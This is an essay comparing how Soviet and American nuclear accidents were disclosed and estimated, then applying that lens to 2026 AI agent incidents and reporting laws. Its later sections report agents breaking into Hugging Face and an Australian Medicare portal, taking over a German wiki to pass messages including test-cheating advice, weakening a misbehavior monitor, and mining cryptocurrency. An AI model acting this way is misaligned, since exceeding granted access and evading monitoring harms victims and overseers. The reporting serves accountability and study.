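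This proxy is flawed because a separate military organization, with its own selected staff and rules, looked after Soviet warheads for most of the Cold War, not the factories. A rich country can also have safe factories and dangerous nuclear operations. The United States had 27 aircraft accidents on the official list because it regularly loaded bombs onto planes, and its factory safety record would not have predicted those accidents.

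Schlosser's own view of weapon design also weakens his bet. He told Drollette that the only entirely safe weapons are those whose nuclear core is stored somewhere else. A complete warhead in a depot is less safe than that, but much safer than one hanging under a fighter that is starting its engine.

The proxy works better where the weapons depended on ordinary Soviet industry. Shipyards built the submarines, and factories made the missiles that leaked. The directorate's trains had special wagons and guards, but they ran on the same tracks as other trains. In June 1988 a freight train carrying industrial explosives blew up at Arzamas, in central Russia, and killed 91 people. A warhead train could have been passing through a station like that one. Nobody has reported such a case, but Schlosser's argument is a fair reason not to treat the count of zero transport accidents as established.

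So Podvig's inference holds best for bombers and Schlosser's for submarines. They really disagree about depots and trains, where the Soviet record is empty.

### How much is known about Soviet practice

The exposure explanation depends on a description of Soviet practice that comes largely from the same memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories as the list of Soviet accidents. In his 2025 paper, Podvig cites the directorate's history for its custody of the weapons and his interview with Khromov for the warheads taken off old UR-100s. He gives no source for his statements about bomber patrols, rail transport, or attaching warheads after fueling, though these may be common knowledge among specialists. By contrast, the flight schedules for American airborne alert are public, and the Air Force made a film about its first test, *Project Headstart* (1959), which appears in the National Security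 Archive's *The Air Force versus Hollywood*.

The lack of known Soviet crashes can't confirm that there were no armed flights, because a small secret program could have had no crashes. If the Soviet Union had secretly flown one armed bomber a day for as long as Chrome Dome lasted, with the American crash rate, it would have made about 2,300 flights with an expected 0.2 crashes, or about a one-in-five chance of at least one.

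The number of people who would have known about routine armed patrols is better evidence that they did not happen. Each flight would have involved a crew, loaders, guards and a command post. When the Soviet Union broke up, some of its heavy bomber regiments were in Ukraine, and many of their officers stayed there, beyond the reach of Russian prosecutors. If there had been such patrols, one of these men would probably have mentioned them in the past thirty years. Outsiders also have some direct knowledge of the trains, because from the 1990s the United States helped pay for safer railcars and for warhead shipments inside Russia. This confirms that warheads moved by train, at least in those years, but does not show how safely they were moved in earlier decades.

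Official descriptions of practice can be wrong even in a fairly open country. The introduction to the American list states that nuclear weapons "are never carried on training flights", but the third accident on the list is the July 1950 crash in Ohio of a B-50 carrying a nuclear weapon on a training mission. Readers can catch the contradiction because the Pentagon published the accident summaries with the claim. Outsiders can't check the semi-official history of the 12th Main Directorate in this way because they have no incident reports to compare it with.

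## Statistical methods for estimating unreported accidents

Economists and political scientists who distrust a government's figures often compare them with a measurement that officials don't control, and use the gap to estimate what the government left out. Nobody has such a measurement for Soviet weapon accidents in general, because an accident like a bomb falling off a trailer doesn't affect any other statistic. But studies of other official figures give some idea of how large reporting bias can be and whether it is mainly a problem in dictatorships. A few cruder methods can also be tried directly on lists of accidents.

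### Accidental deaths in China

In 2004 the Chinese government gave each province "death ceilings" for different categories of accident, and exceeding one would hurt officials' chances of promotion. A province with a ceiling of 200 and 203 actual deaths could meet it by leaving three deaths out of its report. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. If provinces reported honestly, roughly as many should finish just above a ceiling as just below it. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers.

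Some of the clustering could come from preventing deaths, though. A governor whose province had 195 deaths by November might close the most dangerous mines until January. The two economists also found that reported accidental deaths fell more where city officials had safety incentives too, but this could mean that workplaces became safer or that more people had a reason to hide deaths.

The study covers only China, so it can't show that this behavior is specific to autocracies. Targets can also distort records in a democracy. When English hospitals had a four-hour target for emergency patients, an unusual number of patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline.

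### Pandemic deaths and night lights

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments published counts of deaths from the disease and deaths from all causes. Researchers can compare the all-cause count with the number of deaths they would expect based on earlier years. The difference, called excess mortality, includes COVID deaths that officials attributed to something else.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, subtracted official COVID deaths from excess mortality for each month from March 2020 to December 2021. Their best data cover 93 countries. They adjusted for differences in infections, age, vaccination, income, lockdown rules and the quality of government. Autocracies had lower official death rates than democracies, but this advantage disappeared in the excess mortality figures. The gap between the two measures was larger in the most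 autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month. For a country of 50 million, that is 6,350 deaths a month. (The paper gives 57,150 for the whole period, which looks like a slip, because it equals nine months at that rate and the data cover 22.)

A gap between excess mortality and reported COVID deaths doesn't prove that anyone lied. Excess mortality includes people who died of other causes because hospitals were full, and it misses some COVID deaths because lockdowns nearly eliminated influenza, and the drop in flu deaths offset them. Neumayer and Plümper name Russia among the likely under-reporters, but they say they can't prove intent for any individual country except Belarus. They also say that not all autocracies under-report.

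The result is also weaker in a larger sample of 158 countries, where it is no longer statistically significant with one alternative measure of democracy. Many of the added countries had no usable figures for total deaths, so the World Health Organization estimated them, partly from official COVID deaths. A government that hid COVID deaths therefore also lowered the estimate that might have revealed them. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths.

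In *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (2022), Knutsen and Kolvani also conclude that democracies' higher official death tolls mostly reflect under-reporting in autocracies. They add that capable states under-report less, so weak administration may explain some of the unreported deaths.

*Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) found a more widespread problem, estimating that 45 to 55 percent of the 134 governments studied misreported COVID deaths in 2020 and 2021. Together these countries reported 5.08 million deaths, while the paper estimates the real number at 12.47 million. Misreporting was worse in countries where governments faced few constraints, in those that held elections during the period, and in those with a communist past. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*,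 local journalists had obtained some of the death records through freedom of information laws. Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim causation, and they acknowledge that some officials may have counted a death only when they were certain of the cause.

Reporting can also vary within a single autocracy. *Information Manipulation and Repression*, a study of 83 Russian regions, found that the gap between excess mortality and reported COVID deaths depended on the strength of local civil society and the number of seats the opposition held in the regional parliament.

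Reported economic growth can also be compared with satellite measurements of light at night. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) does this for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. A Becker Friedman Institute summary of the paper gives the example of a true growth rate of 2 percent reported as 2.7 percent. Martinez adjusted for many differences between countries and found a larger discrepancy where governments had more reason to exaggerate. That pattern would not be easily explained by autocracies growing in ways that produce less light, such as expanding industries that need few lit streets.

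These studies support the suspicion that an autocracy's record is less complete, but they don't give a correction factor for nuclear accidents. Governments in the 134-country study reported about 41 percent of estimated COVID deaths, whereas in 1989 the American compilers of the criticality list knew of none of the 12 Soviet plant accidents. Governments can evidently keep nuclear accidents much more secret than pandemic deaths, because families know who has died in a pandemic.

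The finding about constraints may be more useful here than the labels "democracy" and "autocracy". American voters in the 1950s could remove a president but had little control over what the Air Force recorded about a damaged bomb. A democracy's nuclear program can therefore be much more secretive than its health ministry.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose they catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50, of which 10 have marks. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the lake has about 500. This method is called capture-recapture. It can also estimate the number of accidents from two lists:

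**N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

The estimated total number of accidents is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of accidents on both. If a retired admiral describes 12 accidents, a shipyard engineer describes 10, and six appear in both accounts, the estimate is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they describe 16 different accidents, so an estimated four appear in neither account.

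The formula assumes that an accident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. If the engineer had read the admiral's memoirs and listed two accidents from them in place of two others, the overlap would be eight and the estimate only 15. The two lists would then contain 14 different accidents, so the record would look almost complete.

The same error can occur even if the authors have never heard of each other. If 10 of 100 accidents were dramatic and 90 were quiet, and each author independently includes 90 percent of the dramatic ones and 10 percent of the quiet ones, each list has 18 accidents. On average, nine will be on both lists, nearly all of them dramatic. The formula then gives 18 × 18 / 9 = 36 accidents instead of 100. Soviet memoirs probably have this problem, since writers are more likely to have heard about a sunken submarine than a dented warhead.

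A source that covers only one kind of accident causes a different problem. Podvig's paper includes six of the eight serious Soviet weapon accidents counted earlier, and a list of submarines that sank with nuclear weapons aboard includes five. Three accidents appear in both, so the formula gives an estimate of 10, two more than the known eight. This estimate is meaningless because a list of sinkings could not have included a silo explosion.

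With so few accidents, the estimate can also depend on a single doubtful match. Soviet doctors described one radiation accident from 1953 or 1954 at the Geneva conference, and the joint criticality list has two Soviet accidents from those years. If the doctors' case is one of the two, the formula gives an estimated total of 1 × 2 / 1 = 2, which implies that none are missing from the list. If it is a third accident, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no finite estimate.

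Statisticians who estimate war deaths use three or more lists, which lets them correct for some of the dependence between sources. But they have thousands of names to match, while only a few Soviet weapon accidents are known.

### Comparing minor and serious accidents

Minor accidents normally outnumber serious ones. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Later researchers found that the ratio varies a good deal between industries, but a record with many disasters and hardly any minor accidents is still suspicious.

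The 1967 circular has about a thousand entries, and the official American list has 21 accidents from the same period, a ratio of nearly 50 to 1. If the Soviet ratio were a fifth of that, there would be about 80 minor accidents to go with the eight known Soviet ones. The public record has almost none, apart from port fires and the two undocumented loading stories that Podvig left out.

The most likely explanation is that minor Soviet incidents had a much lower chance of being disclosed than serious ones. If so, most of the missing Soviet events are probably minor, because minor events are more common and easier to hide. This only weakly supports Podvig's view that outsiders know about the worst accidents. If the Soviet record were missing 400 minor incidents and eight serious accidents, most of the missing events would be minor, but the true number of serious accidents would be double the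 known number.

Soviet crews also had fewer chances to drop a warhead, since most of their warheads stayed in depots while American crews repeatedly loaded and unloaded bombs from aircraft. That could account for part of the difference between the two accident records.

The comparison also depends heavily on a single American document, the circular that Schlosser obtained. Before then, the American public record listed serious accidents and relatively few minor ones, so it looked more like the Soviet record does now. If a similar Soviet collection exists, nobody has released it.

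### How secretive would the Soviet Union have to have been?

The break-even calculation asks how low the Soviet disclosure probability would have to be for the two countries to have had the same number of accidents. Dividing the known accidents by the disclosure probability gives the number that happened. Setting the American and Soviet results equal gives:

**break-even Soviet probability = American probability × known Soviet accidents / known American accidents**

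For all activities, the American count is 34: the official 32, plus the demolition charge fire and the 1961 fire at Lakenheath. The Soviet count is eight. The other rows leave out aircraft accidents and use the range of counts from the comparison of operating practices.

| Comparison | Known American | Known Soviet | Break-even if American probability is 1.0 | If 0.9 | If 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
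| All activities | 34 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Without aircraft, to 1991 | 6 | 8 | Impossible | Impossible | 0.93 |
| Without aircraft, to 1980 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Without aircraft, choices that most favor Moscow | 14 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

"Impossible" means that the Soviet probability would have to be above 1. In those cases, the Soviet Union had more accidents than the United States even if outsiders know about all of its accidents.

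In the first row, with an American disclosure probability of 0.9, the United States would have had about 38 accidents, so the Soviet Union would need 30 hidden ones to match it. If the five known sinkings were the only ones, as seems likely, outsiders would know of just three of the other 33 Soviet accidents, the two silo explosions and the Vilyuchinsk fire. The disclosure probability for those 33 would then be about 9 percent. That is conceivable for accidents inside depots, but it seems too low for explosions that killed a dozen people.

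Aircraft accidents give a sharper result. The United States has 28 known cases, which suggests about 31 in total at a disclosure probability of 0.9. If the Soviet Union had also had 31, and each had even a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that outsiders would know of none would be about 4 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be about 20 percent. Secrecy could therefore explain the empty Soviet aircraft record only if it was nearly perfect for decades. The simpler explanation is that Soviet bombers didn't carry the weapons. (This calculation treats disclosures as independent. A secret that covered the whole practice of armed flights could have kept all the accidents hidden together.)

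Without aircraft, the main count slightly favors the United States, but 14 accidents are too few to conclude much from. If the two countries had the same true number of accidents and disclosed them at the same rate, eight or more of the 14 would be Soviet about 40 percent of the time. For minor incidents, if the two loading stories count as the known Soviet record and the circular as the American one, the break-even probability is about 0.2 percent. Disclosure from a closed military archive could easily be that low, so secrecy alone could explain the whole gap.

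All these figures compare numbers of accidents, not accident rates. Comparing rates requires multiplying the break-even probability by the ratio of American to Soviet exposure. If the United States did about four and a quarter times as much risky weapons handling as the Soviet Union, the counts of 34 and eight would imply equal rates, assuming both countries disclosed the same share of their accidents. If Soviet crews did more handling than American crews, the Soviet disclosure probability would have to be even lower than the table suggests for the rates to match.

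### Why there is no Soviet total

Dividing the eight known accidents by an assumed disclosure probability gives an estimated total, but the result depends heavily on the probability chosen. The total is 10 at a probability of 0.8, 20 at 0.4, and 80 at 0.1. The COVID studies provide no basis for choosing among these values, because reporting a death during a pandemic has little in common with reporting a fire in a weapons depot. The criticality list is a closer comparison, but factory accidents were unusually easy to hide.

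Other statistical tests need far more data than eight accidents provide. Some researchers look for falsified COVID figures by checking how often each first digit appears, but Neumayer and Plümper point out that this requires numbers that vary by a factor of about 10,000. Capture-recapture needs independent sources, but accounts of Soviet accidents often repeat the same few articles and memoirs.

An accident rate also needs a figure for exposure. Podvig gives no number of trips or distances for the transports between Soviet depots. American exposure is better documented for airborne alert than for ordinary loading and transport. Even with good figures, specialists would still have to decide whether a day on submarine patrol should count the same as a day in a silo or a train journey.

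The Russian government may not have a total count of accidents either. Podvig writes that the lack of systematic accounting and analysis limits what nuclear institutions can learn from their accidents, and that secrecy between parts of the system may make this worse. Even with a complete archive, historians might have to compile the list themselves.

One internal Soviet log would be more useful than any of these formulas, even if it covered only one fleet for a few years. Researchers could check how many of the serious accidents in it had already appeared in memoirs or the press. Podvig's confidence would look justified for that fleet if eight out of ten had appeared, but not if only two had.

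## What is known about AI incidents in American and Chinese programs

AI developers keep internal logs of accidents, whereas nobody outside Russia has an internal Soviet accident log to compare with the public record. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reviewed its logs of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, or about one run in 23,500. The figure covers one type of test and only the intrusions that reviewers recognized, but it gives both the number of accidents and the number of runs. No Chinese developer is known to have published anything similar.

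An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer had authorized. The best-documented cases from 2026 involve *agents*, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Developers usually restrict what agents can access during training and testing. In these cases, the restrictions were missing or the agents got around them, and the agents used or entered computers that belonged to someone else.

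### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on July 16 that an intruder had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by a swarm of AI agents, which the company reconstructed from more than 17,000 logged events. The company could tell from the logs what the agents had done, but not whose they were. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model that anyone could download.

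The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could attack software. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Willison (2026), citing a conference talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and only then learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack.

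In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Sandia's safety engineers had a similar problem with accident reports during the Cold War.

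OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these earlier signs in the first public statement, on July 21. It later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behavior, and the groups published 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period starts after the June alert and ends before OpenAI detected the breach, so the public account of how the company missed the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

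### What the companies found in their own records

Anthropic began its search on July 23 because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the oldest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. In one incident, a model released hostile software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

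Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. It therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something its developer did not intend. This is partly convincing, since one of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real. But an older one recognized this in all four of its runs and carried on. A list limited to alignment failures might omit all three incidents, much as the Defense Department dropped the *Luce* warhead from its accident list by reclassifying it.

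*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a comment by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, points out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. The two disclosures are also not independent, since Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. To outsiders, companies that have not searched their records would appear as free of incidents as companies that have searched and said nothing.

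OpenAI's own search found an intrusion in Australia. Early on June 19, local time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some nonpublic data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by August 12, but the company did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

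Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On October 6, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologized to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity. In late July, the company had mentioned only four accounts on outside services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and "a few" from other tests. The hearing also raised the possibility that Australia would never have learned of the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

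Much of the detail became public because a senator asked for the government's correspondence. On November 23, five months after the intrusion, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

### Traces on a German wiki

Outsiders uncovered another case with almost no help from the developer. In late August a few researchers were looking through the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They found that agents had taken over DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and were using it to exchange messages, including advice on cheating in tests. The site had been nearly dead, with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It then received roughly 17,000 posts. (Reuters gives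 more than 15,000 edits.)

About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and server logs pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Linking the agents to OpenAI from these clues is the same kind of inference that the Oak Ridge ecologists made from Soviet papers about contaminated lakes. It had a similar limit, because the researchers could see what the agents wrote on the site but not the reasoning recorded on OpenAI's computers. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* says those records would provide much more evidence about what the agents were trying to do.

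The Reuters story, reprinted as NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites two insiders who said that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. Four insiders said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On September 5, the day after the story appeared, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. Google has also confirmed a case after a press report.

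OpenAI then wrote its own reporting standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published it on September 16 with six reports on concerning behavior from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the framework. In October the company disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system meant to flag misbehavior, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). OpenAI named no affected outsiders in that case, so only the company or one of its employees could have revealed it.

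The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides what to report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives outsiders a second source by publishing results from its own tests of models. OpenAI's July statement reprints one of the institute's charts, which compares how far different models get in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute chose what to measure and counted failures as well as successes, although simulated attacks are not AI incidents.

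### How long disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| German wiki | From May | Some weeks before September 4, according to insiders | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Late September | The Australian government |
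| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face |

Only the case in which the victim noticed the attack became public within days. The others took about three months or more. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government, at least 29 of them after its security team had documented the intrusion.

These delays are short compared with the 44 years before the Jones memo on Goldsboro became public. But a list made in December 2026 cannot include a spring 2026 incident that will stay undisclosed until 2036, so the typical delay is almost certainly longer than the table indicates. A list of nuclear accidents made in 1958 would have understated delays in the same way.

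Victims are also an unreliable source. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not, and the Australian agency seems to have learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. Four organizations are too few to give a useful detection rate, and Hugging Face probably watches its systems more closely than most. Still, if most victims don't notice breaches, the record depends largely on developers searching their own files and choosing to publish what they find.

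The table also cannot show which American company is safest. It lists more cases for OpenAI than for Anthropic, but OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, while Anthropic's published count covers 141,006 cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also received far more scrutiny after July.

### Chinese disclosures

No Chinese developer or authority is known to have reported an agent breaking into another organization. The closest published case comes from a research team linked to Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. At the end of December 2025, the team posted a technical paper about an agent model called ROME. During ROME's training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The researchers first treated it as an ordinary security problem, then traced it to the model. Without being instructed to do either, ROME had opened an unauthorized connection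 to an outside machine and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

This disclosure was voluntary and fairly candid, and it came more than six months before OpenAI's. It was also easy to miss because it is a small part of a long paper about training agents, and the press paid little attention to it until March 2026. Other such passages may exist in Chinese technical reports that few outsiders have read closely.

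Chinese companies have mostly confirmed incidents that others had already made public. In March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed in Anhui province after its driver-assistance system had been in use. Xiaomi published data from the car after people began discussing the crash online. In January 2026, Tencent apologized after its chatbot Yuanbao insulted a user, who had posted screenshots. Outsiders can see a fatal crash or screenshot a chatbot's reply, but they have no such evidence when an agent misbehaves on a company's own servers, so these cases are weak evidence of how often that happens in China.

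Chinese authorities publish enforcement totals more readily than accounts of individual failures. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. Most of the targets were unlawful services and content, such as tools for faking a person's face or voice. In March 2026 the national computer emergency team warned users about security risks in OpenClaw, a popular agent program developed abroad. The warning was not about an incident at a Chinese developer.

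Chinese developers are more open than many American ones in another respect, because they release the weights of many models. With these numerical settings, others can run the models themselves. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the July attack after American commercial models refused to process the logs. Outsiders can test such a model as often as they like, but they can't learn from it what happened on the developer's computers during training.

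The Chinese list is very short, but a lack of known reports is not evidence of a lack of incidents. Several Chinese companies train agents by methods similar to those of their American competitors, and it would be surprising if ROME were the only Chinese agent to have done something its developers had not authorized. The researchers who found the German wiki could in principle find Chinese agents the same way. However, account names that pointed to OpenAI helped them, and they would have more trouble spotting agents that posted in Chinese on an obscure Chinese site.

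### What incident databases count

The two best-known databases that could be used to compare the two countries are the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Volunteers and editors build the first largely from news reports that people submit. The OECD uses software to find and classify news articles. Neither can include an incident that never reaches a journalist or another public source.

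The threshold for inclusion can be very low. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes an outage that prevented users from uploading files for around four hours. According to the AI-generated summary, nobody suffered anything worse than inconvenience, yet the same monitor also lists deaths and break-ins. The American circular of 1967 similarly listed a box of damaged detonators alongside bomber fires.

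National totals also depend on the unit of counting. Anthropic's disclosure could be counted as one event, three incidents or six test runs, and the wiki case as one incident or thousands of edits. Comparing totals without first choosing a unit would repeat the confusion between accidents and weapons in the American figures of 2013.

These databases probably favor cases reported in English. The AI Incident Database accepts reports in other languages, but its editors work mainly in English, and a story about OpenAI or Google is likely to appear in dozens of English articles within a day. A Chinese case may appear only in a local newspaper or in a social media post that the platform later removes. The size of this bias is hard to estimate without searching Chinese sources separately and checking how many of the cases found there are already in the databases. Until someone does that, a higher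 American total in either database mostly shows that journalists can find and report American cases more easily.

### Duties to report

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but to officials rather than the public.

| Rule | What it requires | In force in December 2026? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 |
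| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Nothing yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | Developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | No routine publication of reports |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | No, the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing yet |
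| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators report larger incidents to the authorities, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most others | Yes, since November 1, 2025 | No routine publication of reports |

No individual report under any of these rules appears to be public, though some may have been filed. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and EU officials must keep business secrets confidential.

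The definitions also leave out much. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions caused no such harm. They might still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But that category applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that most of the 2026 cases fall outside the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company says addresses specific regulatory obligations, has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally, but the public cannot check whether OpenAI has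 ever filed a report under it.

The Chinese measures cover cybersecurity incidents in general, so they would apply to the victim of a large enough intrusion whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. They might not cover a model that misbehaved without harming a network. A separate 2023 rule requires providers of public chatbots to correct unlawful output and report it to the authorities. Companies also have reason to be careful about whom they tell first. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in widely used software to its American maintainers. The industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

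### Why American companies are closed programs too

A *closed program* is one whose accident record outsiders cannot check, whether a state or a company runs it. By that definition, American AI companies run closed programs, even though they work in a country with a free press.

FOIA does not cover private companies' own files. A requester might obtain an email OpenAI sent to an agency, though the agency could withhold confidential business information. Australia's freedom of information law works similarly. The country's industry department released a file under that law, DISR (2026), containing messages from OpenAI about a publicity event in December 2025, with some names blacked out. The department could release the messages because it had received them, but it could not have released OpenAI's internal discussion of the event.

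Employees can disclose information that requesters cannot obtain, and some now have legal protection when they do. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them. It does not protect conversations with reporters, so the people who told Reuters about the wiki had good reason to stay anonymous, as the officers behind the Minot story did in 2007. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report dangers to public safety to a supervisor or a public body. EU law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can also protect someone who goes public, for example when officials have failed to act on an earlier report. China does not appear to have a comparable law for AI employees.

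Courts and legislatures can demand a company's documents, but usually only after they know there is something to ask about. Schlosser could use FOIA to get the Jones memo, but nobody can use it to get OpenAI's internal notes on why its staff let the test continue on June 27. Unlike a federal agency, OpenAI also has no general duty to preserve those notes for historians.

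## Judging the safety of AI programs that outsiders cannot inspect

In 2023, two American researchers used Soviet nuclear history to argue that the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China. Neither country had much of an AI accident record at the time. American companies have since disclosed several break-ins by their own AI agents, while Chinese developers have disclosed almost nothing, so a reader who only counted cases would now conclude that the danger is greater in the United States.

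### The argument from Chernobyl

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, open their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, with Chernobyl. They write that while the superpowers' arms race held everyone's attention, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War came from a badly designed reactor and a series of operator mistakes at an obscure power station. They say authoritarian mishandling then made it worse. They see a similar rivalry forming over AI and warn that Beijing's haste has led to disasters before.

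Drexel and Kelley gave their reasons more fully in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley begins by noting that about four in five Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. She worries about the sources of this optimism, though she doesn't consider optimism dangerous in itself. She describes a loose safety culture, an eagerness to pursue what more cautious Americans won't, and a long history of mishandled crises. She also points to "disaster amnesia", meaning that the state suppresses the memory of accidents to avoid public anger.

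Drexel's examples are the COVID-19 outbreak and He Jiankui, the scientist who created gene-edited babies. Kelley adds that officials harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about COVID, SARS in 2002 and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. A Chinese engineer who knew of an AI accident would therefore expect reporting it to bring severe punishment and have little public effect.

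Drexel repeated the argument in *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 CNAS report written with Caleb Withers. The report compares China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 with earlier forced drives that ended badly, including the Great Leap Forward and the commercial satellite launch industry. It also argues that a country that thinks it is slightly behind in a technology race will take the greatest risks to catch up.

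Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The opinion figures match a 2022 Ipsos survey that asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. People can like a translation app without approving of carelessness in a laboratory. The disasters are real, but Drexel and Kelley picked them because they were disasters and don't say how many risky Chinese projects went well. Not all of the examples show amnesia either, since a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison and the legislature then made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos.

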